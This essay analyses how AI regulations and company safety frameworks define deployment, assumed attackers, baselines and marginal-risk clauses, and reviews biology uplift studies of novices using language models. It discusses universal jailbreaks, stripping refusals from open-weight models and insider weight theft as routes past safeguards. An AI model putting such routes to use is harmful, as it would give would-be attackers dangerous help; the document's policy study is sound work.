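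Reaching 10,000 users does not by itself decide whether a model is designated, because designation rests on an overall assessment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. A model with fewer users can also face the systemic-risk duties, because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. That presumption is enough for the duties to apply unless the developer can rebut it.

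The number of business users is meant to capture how far a model's effects can spread through the economy. Under the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, a significant impact can come from a model's reach or from its negative effects on matters such as public health and security. Business users extend a model's reach by building it into their own products. If 10,000 firms use the same model and each serves 500 customers, a fault in that model could affect 5 million people.

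California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, sets a higher threshold for a narrower purpose. It covers generative AI systems that have more than one million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in California. Developers must offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio that their systems produced, and must build markings into that content. The concern is that people can't tell synthetic media from real recordings. This problem grows with the amount of synthetic media in circulation, for which the number of users is a rough proxy. The threshold also spares small developers the cost of building a detection tool.

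### NTIA and "widely available" weights

American officials considered a similar count for published weights. President Biden had ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study powerful models whose weights were "widely available". In February 2024 the agency requested public comment in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, acknowledging that the term had no clear definition. It asked whether to define "widely available" by level of distribution, with 10,000 entities, one million entities and open publication as possible thresholds.

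GitHub, a platform for sharing code, replied that wide availability depends on whether people discover the weights. "Even for content posted publicly on the internet, the default state is obscurity," it wrote in a comment quoted in NTIA's *Background*.

NTIA did not adopt a number. Its final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), uses "widely available" for weights that a developer has "released openly to the public", by download or other means. The number of people and organisations using a model remained only as one of ten factors for deciding which models to monitor, and NTIA's *Recommendations* lists it without a threshold. Neither the 2025 export control on model weights nor the three state laws set a number for "widely". The export control relied on the general test for "published", and a single recipient is enough to meet the state laws' definition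 of "deploy".

### Four cases

The table applies these definitions to four invented releases of one model. A large company trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the White House order covers it. In the first three releases, the company hosts the model. The pilot gives 50 vetted firms access for their ordinary work. The company has admitted 400,000 consumers to the free app and has 700,000 more on the waiting list. In the fourth release, the company has posted the weights for anyone to download, but only 200 people have used them.

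| Definition | Staff only | Pilot, 50 firms | App with waiting list | Download, 200 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deploy" in California, New York and Illinois | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Deploy" in New York's original text | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Placing on the market" in the EU | Only for some internal uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White House order (voluntary) | No, until a release is planned | Yes, if the firms are trusted partners | Yes | Yes |
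| 10,000 business users in the EU | No | No | No | No |
| SB 942's one million a month | No | No | Unclear | No |
| "Widely available" weights (NTIA, 2024) | No | No | No | Yes |

The pilot would not count as deployment in the three states if the firms' main purpose were to evaluate the model. Companies have some room to choose whether to call a pilot evaluation or deployment, since a bank that tries out a model on its own software is both testing the model and using it.

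It is unclear whether SB 942 covers the app, because the law counts visitors as well as users. The 400,000 people admitted are well short of the one-million threshold, but adding everyone who visits the sign-up page to check their place in the queue could bring the total to 1.1 million. Counting people on the waiting list would make little sense, since they can't generate images, but the word "visitors" could include them.

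The first-outsider tests treat the pilot, the app and the download alike, although the company can cut off any of the 50 firms in the pilot but can never recall the downloaded weights. The user counts wrongly group the download with staff-only use, even though anyone in the world can get the weights. Only NTIA's definition singles out the download, but it leaves out the 400,000 people using the app.

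### When user numbers follow the harm

User counts are a suitable threshold for harms that grow with use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 each month. That would happen about once every ten months with 10,000 users, but ten times a month with a million. A regulator with limited staff should start with the chatbot that has a million users.

One successful user may be enough to cause mass harm with a biological weapon. The number of users still matters in such cases, though less directly, because it affects the chance that one of them is a capable attacker. If one user in a million is, the chance that a group of *n* users includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. This is 0.02% for 200 users and 63% for a million, so the download with 200 users looks far safer than an app with a million.

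But this assumes that users are a random sample of the public, and people who seek out an obscure model with no working safeguards may not be. If one in 500 of them is a capable attacker, the chance that the 200 users include at least one rises to 33%. The simple model of added misuse depends on how many would-be attackers have access, and the total number of users is a poor guide to that when attackers can choose their tools.

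A user count also leaves out people who have access but have not used it. GitHub's point about obscurity is partly right for casual misuse, but someone planning an attack for months has time to search. The 200 downloads can also become 20,000 in a week without the developer doing anything. A duty that begins at 10,000 users would then come too late to prevent the spread, whereas the app's developer could still tighten its safeguards at that point.

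Defenders of user counts can reply that these counts are easy to verify. An auditor can inspect a company's sign-up and billing records, whereas judging whether a model gives expert-level help with a weapon takes specialists, who may disagree. The White House order relies on classified tests that outsiders can't check. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's main definitions each year, to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

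This is a fair objection to relying on capability tests alone, but it isn't a reason to prefer user counts to the first-outsider test. It is easier to show that one third party has a model than that 10,000 do, since a single contract or a public download page is enough. User counts are also less exact than they look. One person with a phone and a laptop may appear as two monthly visitors, and a hosting company that resells a model to 20,000 firms may appear in the developer's records as one business user. Users of published weights are even harder to count, because people can pass copies on. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download from one another and no single party is in control.

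SB 53's review must also favour definitions that let a developer know, before it trains or deploys a model, whether the law will apply. User counts are poorly suited to this because nobody knows before launch how many people will use a model. A developer does know when it is about to give the model to its first customer, so that is the better time to require an assessment of weapons and hacking risks. Duties such as marking synthetic media can wait until a service is large.

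## The assumed user and the baseline in company thresholds

The laws in the last section depend on whether anyone outside the company has a model, or on how many people do. AI companies' own safety frameworks depend instead on whether a model would let someone with a certain level of skill do something dangerous that they couldn't do before. Access affects these thresholds through the description of that user and through the baseline, which is what the user could already do.

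### Who the user is

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two thresholds in this field, called High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

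| Threshold | Who is helped | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and use it | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Design, test, produce and spread an agent that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
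| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model make a threat by itself with connected equipment | No year stated |

OpenAI's use of "novice" is misleading because the company defines novices as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which includes a biology graduate but not a carpenter. Anthropic's wording for known weapons covers much the same people but is looser about the field, so it could include a programmer, whose technical background is perhaps not relevant. If a company recruits programmers as its novices for a test, many may fail at steps that a biology graduate would manage with the model's help, and the company could wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold.

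Neither definition covers people with no technical training. Righetti estimates that a future AI coach would enable about 2 million science and engineering graduates to make a virus, along with 1.8 million people without such a degree. A model that can coach complete beginners will usually help graduates too, so it would still cross the threshold. But a company that tests only graduates won't know whether the model has made 2 million people newly capable or nearly 4 million.

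Anthropic describes the user more fully in its threshold for new weapons, giving the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. The team lacks one of the world's top specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds, and a model crosses the threshold if it can take that person's place. In March 2025, Anthropic had added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs", according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It last revised the wording for new weapons in May 2026. Many more groups could raise a few million dollars than could run a state weapons programme, so the pool of possible attackers is larger under the current wording.

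Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to actors with low to medium resources, and Meta's to actors with low or moderate skill. Meta's description includes a rich beginner but not a virologist with no money, and Google DeepMind's does the opposite.

OpenAI's High threshold for hacking does not specify a user. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. A threshold with an assumed user would be more likely to cover that case.

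The choice of user also affects how strong safeguards have to be. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For new weapons, safeguards should hold against well-funded attackers with their own staff. At Anthropic's threshold for automated research, safeguards should hold against leading states and the company's own employees, including the chief executive.

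When Anthropic narrowed an earlier security standard in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders, partly because the danger from known weapons involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many requests, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. That reasoning holds if the thief keeps the model, but an employee who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded copy, so the number of possible thieves is a poor guide to how many people would end up with access.

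OpenAI's wording may change soon. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the High and Critical levels on 3 September, when it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework for the safety arguments it wants before large training runs, but it didn't describe this as the promised rewrite. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest, so its wording still applies.

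### How many novices, how often and with what money

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticises the High threshold for biology, because it's unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. Among Righetti's 20 million science and engineering graduates, 0.01% would be 2,000 people.

There is a case for the lower reading, since a single success could be enough for a disaster. But Righetti's baseline estimate was that 1% of those graduates could already make a virus without the future AI, a hundred times the 0.01%. The threshold therefore makes sense only if it counts people who succeed *because of* the model. OpenAI does ask for "counterfactual" assistance, meaning a difference from what would have happened otherwise. The assistance must also be "meaningful", but OpenAI doesn't say how big a difference that requires.

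It is also unclear how often a novice has to succeed. Suppose that with a model's help a novice has a 2% chance of making some pathogen on each attempt, and that an attempt costs $4,000 and takes two weeks. A study with one attempt per person would find a success rate of 2%. Someone with $100,000 and about a year could try 25 times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. (Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failure, which raises the figure, or repeat the same mistake, which lowers it.) The model and the novice are the same in both cases, but a company could easily judge 2% to be below the threshold and 40% to be above it.

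Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has similar gaps. It requires that a model be able to "significantly help" people, but sets no success rate, budget or deadline. The threshold for new weapons is better. It gives the budget's order of magnitude, and a natural benchmark is how the same team would do with a top specialist. If the team would succeed one time in five with the specialist and one time in six with the model, the model has more or less replaced the specialist. The threshold still sets no deadline, and nobody can run this comparison as an experiment, but two assessors would at least be estimating the same thing.

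Companies usually decide whether a model has crossed a threshold without counting how many novices succeed. OpenAI uses quick automated tests, each with a score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold, along with slower studies and the judgement of its safety advisers. One test has 156 questions in which the model must work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. To create them, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changed those that came from publications, and made up three realistic errors for each. OpenAI then gave the questions to 12 other PhD experts and set the cutoff at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused.

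This is good evidence that Astra can supply knowledge that people normally gain only at the bench. It is weaker evidence that Astra would help novices, because each question describes the failed experiment in an expert's words, including the details that matter. A novice may not notice that the sample was mixed the wrong way, and so may never mention it. The model could then outscore most experts on the test and still not rescue the novice's experiment. The test could also understate the help a novice would get, because patient, well-chosen follow-up questions from a model might help more than a high score on short questions suggests.

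The cut-offs for Critical rely even more on judgement. In one test, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. OpenAI set the cut-off at 0.60, where 1 means perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI admits that choosing a cut-off for this test is difficult. The test uses a harmless protein as a proxy for dangerous design work, so a score of 0.60 doesn't correspond to any particular number of experts who could make a new pathogen.

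OpenAI has sometimes responded to the uncertainty by assuming that a model has reached the threshold. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give meaningful help. That is a sensible response to a vague threshold, but the vagueness would also have allowed OpenAI to wait for better evidence.

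A company could write a more exact threshold. For example, it could commit to act if more than 3% of biology graduates with $20,000 and six months could make a specified agent with the model, compared with 1% without it. Outsiders could then check whether the company had kept this commitment. Anthropic argues against fixing such details in advance. When it dropped its prespecified tests in 2024, it explained that they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often. It now wants developers to make a strong case for safety, but concedes that one developer's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's.

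Anthropic's point is about tests, but the missing numbers are part of the threshold. A company can change how it estimates the share of novices who would succeed without changing the share it considers unacceptable. If it fixes neither the method nor the unacceptable share, it can always reach the conclusion that suits it, and no outsider can show that it has broken its policy.

### A fixed year or whatever is public now

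Any claim that a model helps someone needs a baseline. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic uses a world with "only the best AI models as of 2023". That baseline includes chatbots, which were common by then, so help that the best models of 2023 already gave doesn't count against a new model.

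The two companies' baselines also differ in what they restrict. Anthropic's footnote limits only the AI models, while OpenAI's wording covers "tools" in general, so it could include laboratory equipment and DNA-ordering services. Suppose a kit sold since 2024 makes one step of a procedure much easier. If a tester compares novices who have today's model and the kit with novices who have only the tools of 2021, some of the difference in results will be due to the kit. The tester can avoid this by giving both groups the kit and withholding only the AI from the second, but then the second group has more than the tools of 2021.

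OpenAI's baseline also assumes unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, which makes a model look safer than it is. Few real novices have that access, because a paper may be behind a paywall, a program may be hard to install, and a beginner may not know what to search for. If 3% of novices would succeed with every 2021 tool at hand, but only 1% would with the tools they would actually find and use, a model that gets 4% of them to succeed appears to add one percentage point when in practice it adds three.

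Many comparisons instead use a moving baseline, meaning whatever is public on the day of the assessment. The American export control on model weights did this with its floating line, and Reflection did it when comparing Beam with other open-weight models. The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline makes a large difference over several releases. Suppose that in the year used as a fixed baseline, 10 out of every 1,000 people who attempt a certain attack would succeed. Five models then come out in turn, each raising the number of successes by 10% over the one before.

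| Release | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the fixed year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | | |
| First | 11.0 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 12.1 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 13.3 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 16.1 | 10% | 61% |

If a company has decided to act at an increase of 25%, the fixed baseline triggers action at the third release. The moving baseline never shows an increase of more than 10%, so it wouldn't trigger action no matter how many releases followed, even if every measurement were accurate.

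The moving baseline is still the right one for some decisions. Suppose a government is deciding whether to block the fifth release when people already have the fourth. Blocking it would prevent about 1.5 successes per 1,000 attempts, but the other 4.6 that AI has added would happen anyway. The fixed baseline is better for deciding how much protection is needed, such as whether to screen DNA orders more strictly. It is a poor basis for assigning blame, because using it means attributing the whole 61% rise to the fifth developer, who caused less than a quarter of it.

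A fixed baseline year also gets harder to use as time passes. To compare a model with the tools of 2021, a tester has to find people who will work without AI and keep them away from the AI answers now in search results. Some of these people will have learned biology with a chatbot. The baseline may also become irrelevant if everyone has had dangerous help for years and no company can take it away. OpenAI's framework already uses more than one baseline year, since its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research compares OpenAI's researchers with their own 2024 baseline.

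OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline, at different steps. It compares a model with a 2021 baseline to decide whether the model has reached High. When it decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same threshold, along with any public evidence of how well those developers protect them. Another company's release can therefore affect whether OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient, but not whether its model counts as High.

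### The marginal-risk clauses

Both companies have rules for what happens if a competitor releases something dangerous. OpenAI's clause covers the case in which another developer has a model at High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may require less of its own safeguards. Fortune (2025) described the result as OpenAI being willing to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The argument behind such a clause goes roughly like this:

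1. A rival's model has the dangerous capability, and its safeguards are weaker than ours.
2. The people who might misuse our model can get the same capability from the rival's.
3. They would gain nothing further from ours if we relaxed its safeguards.
4. Relaxing them would therefore not add meaningfully to the total risk.

The first premise is about the rival's model, and a company can often check it by testing that model. The second is about access and is much harder to check. OpenAI's clause is loosely worded on this point, because it refers to a rival that might "develop or release" a dangerous system, and outsiders gain nothing from a system that a rival develops but keeps to itself. The clause should rule out this case by allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. That condition also has to cover the second and third premises,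 which the clause doesn't mention separately.

OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. But staying more protective than a careless rival may not require much. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 950 of every 1,000 dangerous requests and the rival's stop 500. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 600 and still be more protective, but its model would answer 350 more dangerous requests. If everyone who sent them could have got the same answer from the rival's model, the added risk is zero. If half of those requests came from people who couldn't, because they didn't know about the rival's model or couldn't afford to run it, then 175 requests would get dangerous help that they wouldn't have got before. OpenAI could therefore stay more protective than the rival and still fail the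 condition about overall risk, and it would need good information on access to notice.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* nevertheless calls the clause good. The post expresses no trust that OpenAI will stay more protective than its rivals, but says a promise to admit the change and provide evidence is better than no promise. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. This defence is reasonable because a company under commercial pressure might relax its safeguards anyway, and without the clause it would have a reason to do so quietly.

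Anthropic's version is broader because it concerns whether to go ahead with a model at all. Its previous policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that the total risk depends on all developers together. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could then end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

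The policy limits how Anthropic may use this argument. Anthropic's regular risk reports must always analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must also explain how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what part the comparison played in its decision. It must then describe the benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If the argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

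Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it is clearly ahead of all its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that its model is safe. This is a useful limit, because a company that is clearly ahead can't cite another company's model to justify its own. But the promise applies only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and a model below that threshold could still be extremely helpful to people making weapons.

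The main objection to marginal arguments is that each release becomes an excuse for the next. If five different companies had made the five releases in the table, each could truthfully have said that its own model added only 10%. Anthropic defines a marginal analysis as one that considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The fifth company could not have avoided the risks posed by the earlier models, but the companies that released those models could have.

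The reply is that one company holding back alone may not lower the total risk. If the fifth company withholds its model and a sixth releases an equally capable one the next day, people can still do everything the fifth company's model would have allowed. The sixth company may also have worse safeguards. On this view, the solution is a rule that binds every company, and Anthropic does recommend that outside bodies oversee all the leading developers.

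I find the reply's logic sound as far as it goes,

 but its force depends on how soon an equivalent model would arrive, and with what safeguards. If a rival would release one the next day, holding back achieves almost nothing. If it would take a year, software companies have a year to fix the flaws that the model can find, and governments have a year to tighten controls on dangerous materials. A temporary reduction in risk is still a reduction.

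Anthropic's reasoning also supports continued development better than it supports release, because a company can do safety research on a model that only its own staff can use. The company may need revenue from public products to fund that research, but that is a separate argument, and it would have to be weighed against the harm that outside users could do.

### The lag between closed and published models

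The lag between closed and published models gives a rough idea of how long a developer can delay public access to a capability by keeping its model closed. The lag may be longer in some fields than in others, so a company that used a general figure to judge hacking risk could be off by several months.

Suppose published models match closed ones after four months on general benchmarks but after eight months on hacking, and a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January. If the company relies on the general gap, it will expect a published model to have the skill by May and might relax its safeguards then. But no published model would have the skill until September, so for four months the company would be giving people a hacking skill they couldn't get from any published model.

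These gaps measure what the models can do, so they give the earliest date a published model might offer the same help. A well-funded team can start using a model the day its weights appear, while a novice may have to wait for a cheap host or a smaller version. The same release can therefore change the baseline for Anthropic's well-resourced team months before it changes the one for OpenAI's novice.

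## What biology uplift studies say about skill and access

Uplift studies test whether an AI model helps the kind of person that a company's threshold describes. Researchers give one group an AI model and another group only the internet, set both the same tasks, and measure uplift as the difference in their results. They must decide who counts as a novice, which models to provide, whether to leave the safeguards on and whether to supply a laboratory, so each result holds for one kind of access.

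### Written plans

The first studies tested only planning. In a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, 36 people ranging from novices to experts planned a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Neither chatbot made a significant difference to the scores, which were slightly lower with one and slightly higher with the other. But the participants used ordinary public versions of the models and complained about refusals, so the result doesn't separate the models' capabilities from the effect of their safeguards.

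Anthropic ran its own trials in 2025, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift as notable and lists it among the reasons Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation. The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies were tiny, sometimes with only eight to ten participants. In March 2025 Anthropic had reported that even the best plan from its novices contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. A better plan is still uplift, but a plan that would fail doesn't meet a threshold based on making a weapon.

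Reflection's small trial of Beam and Kimi K3, reported in November 2026, also assessed written work. Its 20 participants had no science background and no more than an undergraduate education. They had five hours and could use only the model assigned to them. An expert marked each plan against 14 requirements, and 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

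The trial had no group without AI to compare with, so it can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros do suggest that most beginners make no progress in an afternoon. The 56 is harder to dismiss, because a threat assessment has to consider exceptional users as well as typical ones.

### Problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran a much larger study for SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. Ten people from outside the sciences, including graduates in English and film, answered hard biology questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. Another 47, with a science or engineering background and some programming experience, worked on longer coding problems either with AI or without it. Those with AI could use several leading mid-2025 models side by side, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5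 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They scored 41% on practical questions about work with human pathogens, compared with 10% without AI, and 28% on virology, compared with 5%. On most sets, their scores also kept rising as they spent more time, while scores without AI barely changed.

After statistical adjustment, novices' chance of a right answer rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, about a 3.4-fold increase. That is a large effect, but the novices still got roughly five out of six answers wrong. The headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), is higher because it is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and they rose about fourfold, from 5/95 (0.053) to 17/83 (0.205).

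Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three, including the pathogen questions, where the experts scored 31%. But the comparison favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the pathogen and virology questions.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, and in most cases a novice would have done better to copy the model's answer. On general molecular biology, the leading model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. Novices with AI did better on one broad test of difficult questions, scoring 28% to the best model's 21%, but a few participants had found questions from that test online, so the result is weak evidence that people improve on the model's performance.

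The only set on which AI didn't help was a long virology problem. Both groups received the scientific paper that describes the central method, and the group with AI scored 53% against 58% for the group without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper provided much of the help that AI would otherwise have given. If they are right, part of the uplift on the other sets came from finding the right source quickly, and its size depends on how well the baseline group searches. The evidence is shaky, because models refused some requests on this problem and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

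The study's researchers used a language model to sort participants' written comments, and 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting information despite the safeguards. The abstract's wording is stronger, that they reported little difficulty. Someone who never mentions refusals may have got past them easily or may never have met one. Many of the tasks were exam-style questions, and the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The figure is good evidence that ordinary safeguards in mid-2025 let through a lot of advanced biology, but it is weak evidence about what happened to people who asked openly for help with a weapon.

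### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of these participants did laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the first large trial in which participants did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, to one of two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

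The participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety but no techniques, and didn't tell them which materials to use. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The judges didn't know which participants had access to AI.

The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap that small. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

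So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish. At the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing.

Other results tended to favour the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, it was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task.

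The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. From it, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, though probably not a tripling. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it less reliable than the comparison they had registered in advance. For the three core tasks together, the estimate from the same model was 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), which gives no sign that gains on single tasks compounded over the sequence.

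The trial's results for mid-2025 models were all far below the elevenfold rise that Righetti, one of its senior authors, had separately estimated for science and engineering graduates with a future AI coach.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

The obvious explanation is hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge. People learn it by doing and watching, and it includes knowing how healthy cells look and how to keep a sample clean. It is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

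Yet hands-on skill explains less than one might expect. Growing cells is thought to depend heavily on hands-on skill, but more than half of the internet group did it without a teacher. Far fewer people assembled the DNA correctly, which depends much more on choosing the right designs and materials. Hong and colleagues found that the models often got these choices wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to request the wrong ones.

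SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. This matters for forecasts because better models can correct the advice but can't directly give someone hands-on skill.

Novices also have trouble using what a model knows, because they may leave out details that an expert would mention or fail to recognise a wrong answer. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of a failed experiment is often the quickest way to describe it. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced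 that it would have helped them.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that any such trial measures the combined effect of a model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. Some of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had already worked in testing language models or writing prompts, while Active Site's participants had four hours of training. Part of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from experience with AI rather than from anything to do with laboratories.

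Some of the remaining gap between written tests and laboratory results is due to arithmetic. A written test gives credit for each answer separately, but a laboratory project fails if any essential step fails. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will complete all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step, the figure is 35%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent and Active Site allowed retries. But they show how a model can be right most of the time and still leave most projects unfinished, and how a modest improvement in advice could later produce a jump in completed projects.

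Ratios are also hard to compare across tasks, because the largest possible increase depends on how many people succeed without AI. When 55% of people can grow cells without AI, a model can multiply the success rate by at most about 1.8, which would bring it to 100%, but when only 5% answer a virology question correctly, the rate can rise twentyfold.

### Access in the studies and outside them

The three studies in the table gave their participants very different things, and none of them reproduced what a member of the public has.

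| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Reflection | Member of the public, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 from three companies | Several leading models of mid-2025 | Beam or Kimi K3 | Newer hosted models, and open-weight models they can run or rent |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Ordinary safeguards on | No removal reported | On for hosted models, removable if the weights are published |
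| Training | Four hours on using AI, plus laboratory safety | None reported, but some had tested AI models before | None reported | Usually none |
| Laboratory | Fully equipped, materials supplied | None | None | None, except through work or study |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | 5 hours | No fixed limit |

The laboratory makes the biggest difference. Active Site's participants worked in a facility that was already equipped and stocked, so they didn't have to buy anything, set up equipment or hide what they were doing. They also did the tasks as separate exercises, some of them simplified, rather than taking one product from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that a participant could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

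Suppose a trial finds that AI raises novices' success rate in a supplied laboratory from 5% to 7%. Among 1,000 novice would-be attackers, that increase would add 20 expected successes if all of them could get into a suitable laboratory, but 0.4 if only 20 could. Estimating the risk therefore also requires knowing how many attackers have laboratory access, which the trial doesn't measure.

Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, which filter requests and answers. An ordinary customer in 2025 had no setting to turn these classifiers off, but open-weight models have since made unfiltered access fairly realistic. On questions about work with human pathogens, the leading models in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 41% on their own. The thirteen open-weight models that Reflection tested in 2026 scored between 48% and 61% on a later version of the same test. The question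 sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that anyone who can run or rent one of these models and remove its refusals now has written biology help at least as good as Active Site's participants had.

In other ways, the participants were more restricted than a real attacker would be. They could read online forums but not post questions, and they couldn't email anyone for advice. They had to leave their work behind when a session ended and couldn't study at home. They also couldn't use other companies' models or build their own tools on top of the ones supplied. So although the trial supplied a laboratory and turned off the filters, it was not a worst case, and Hong and colleagues say it may be unsuitable for estimating one.

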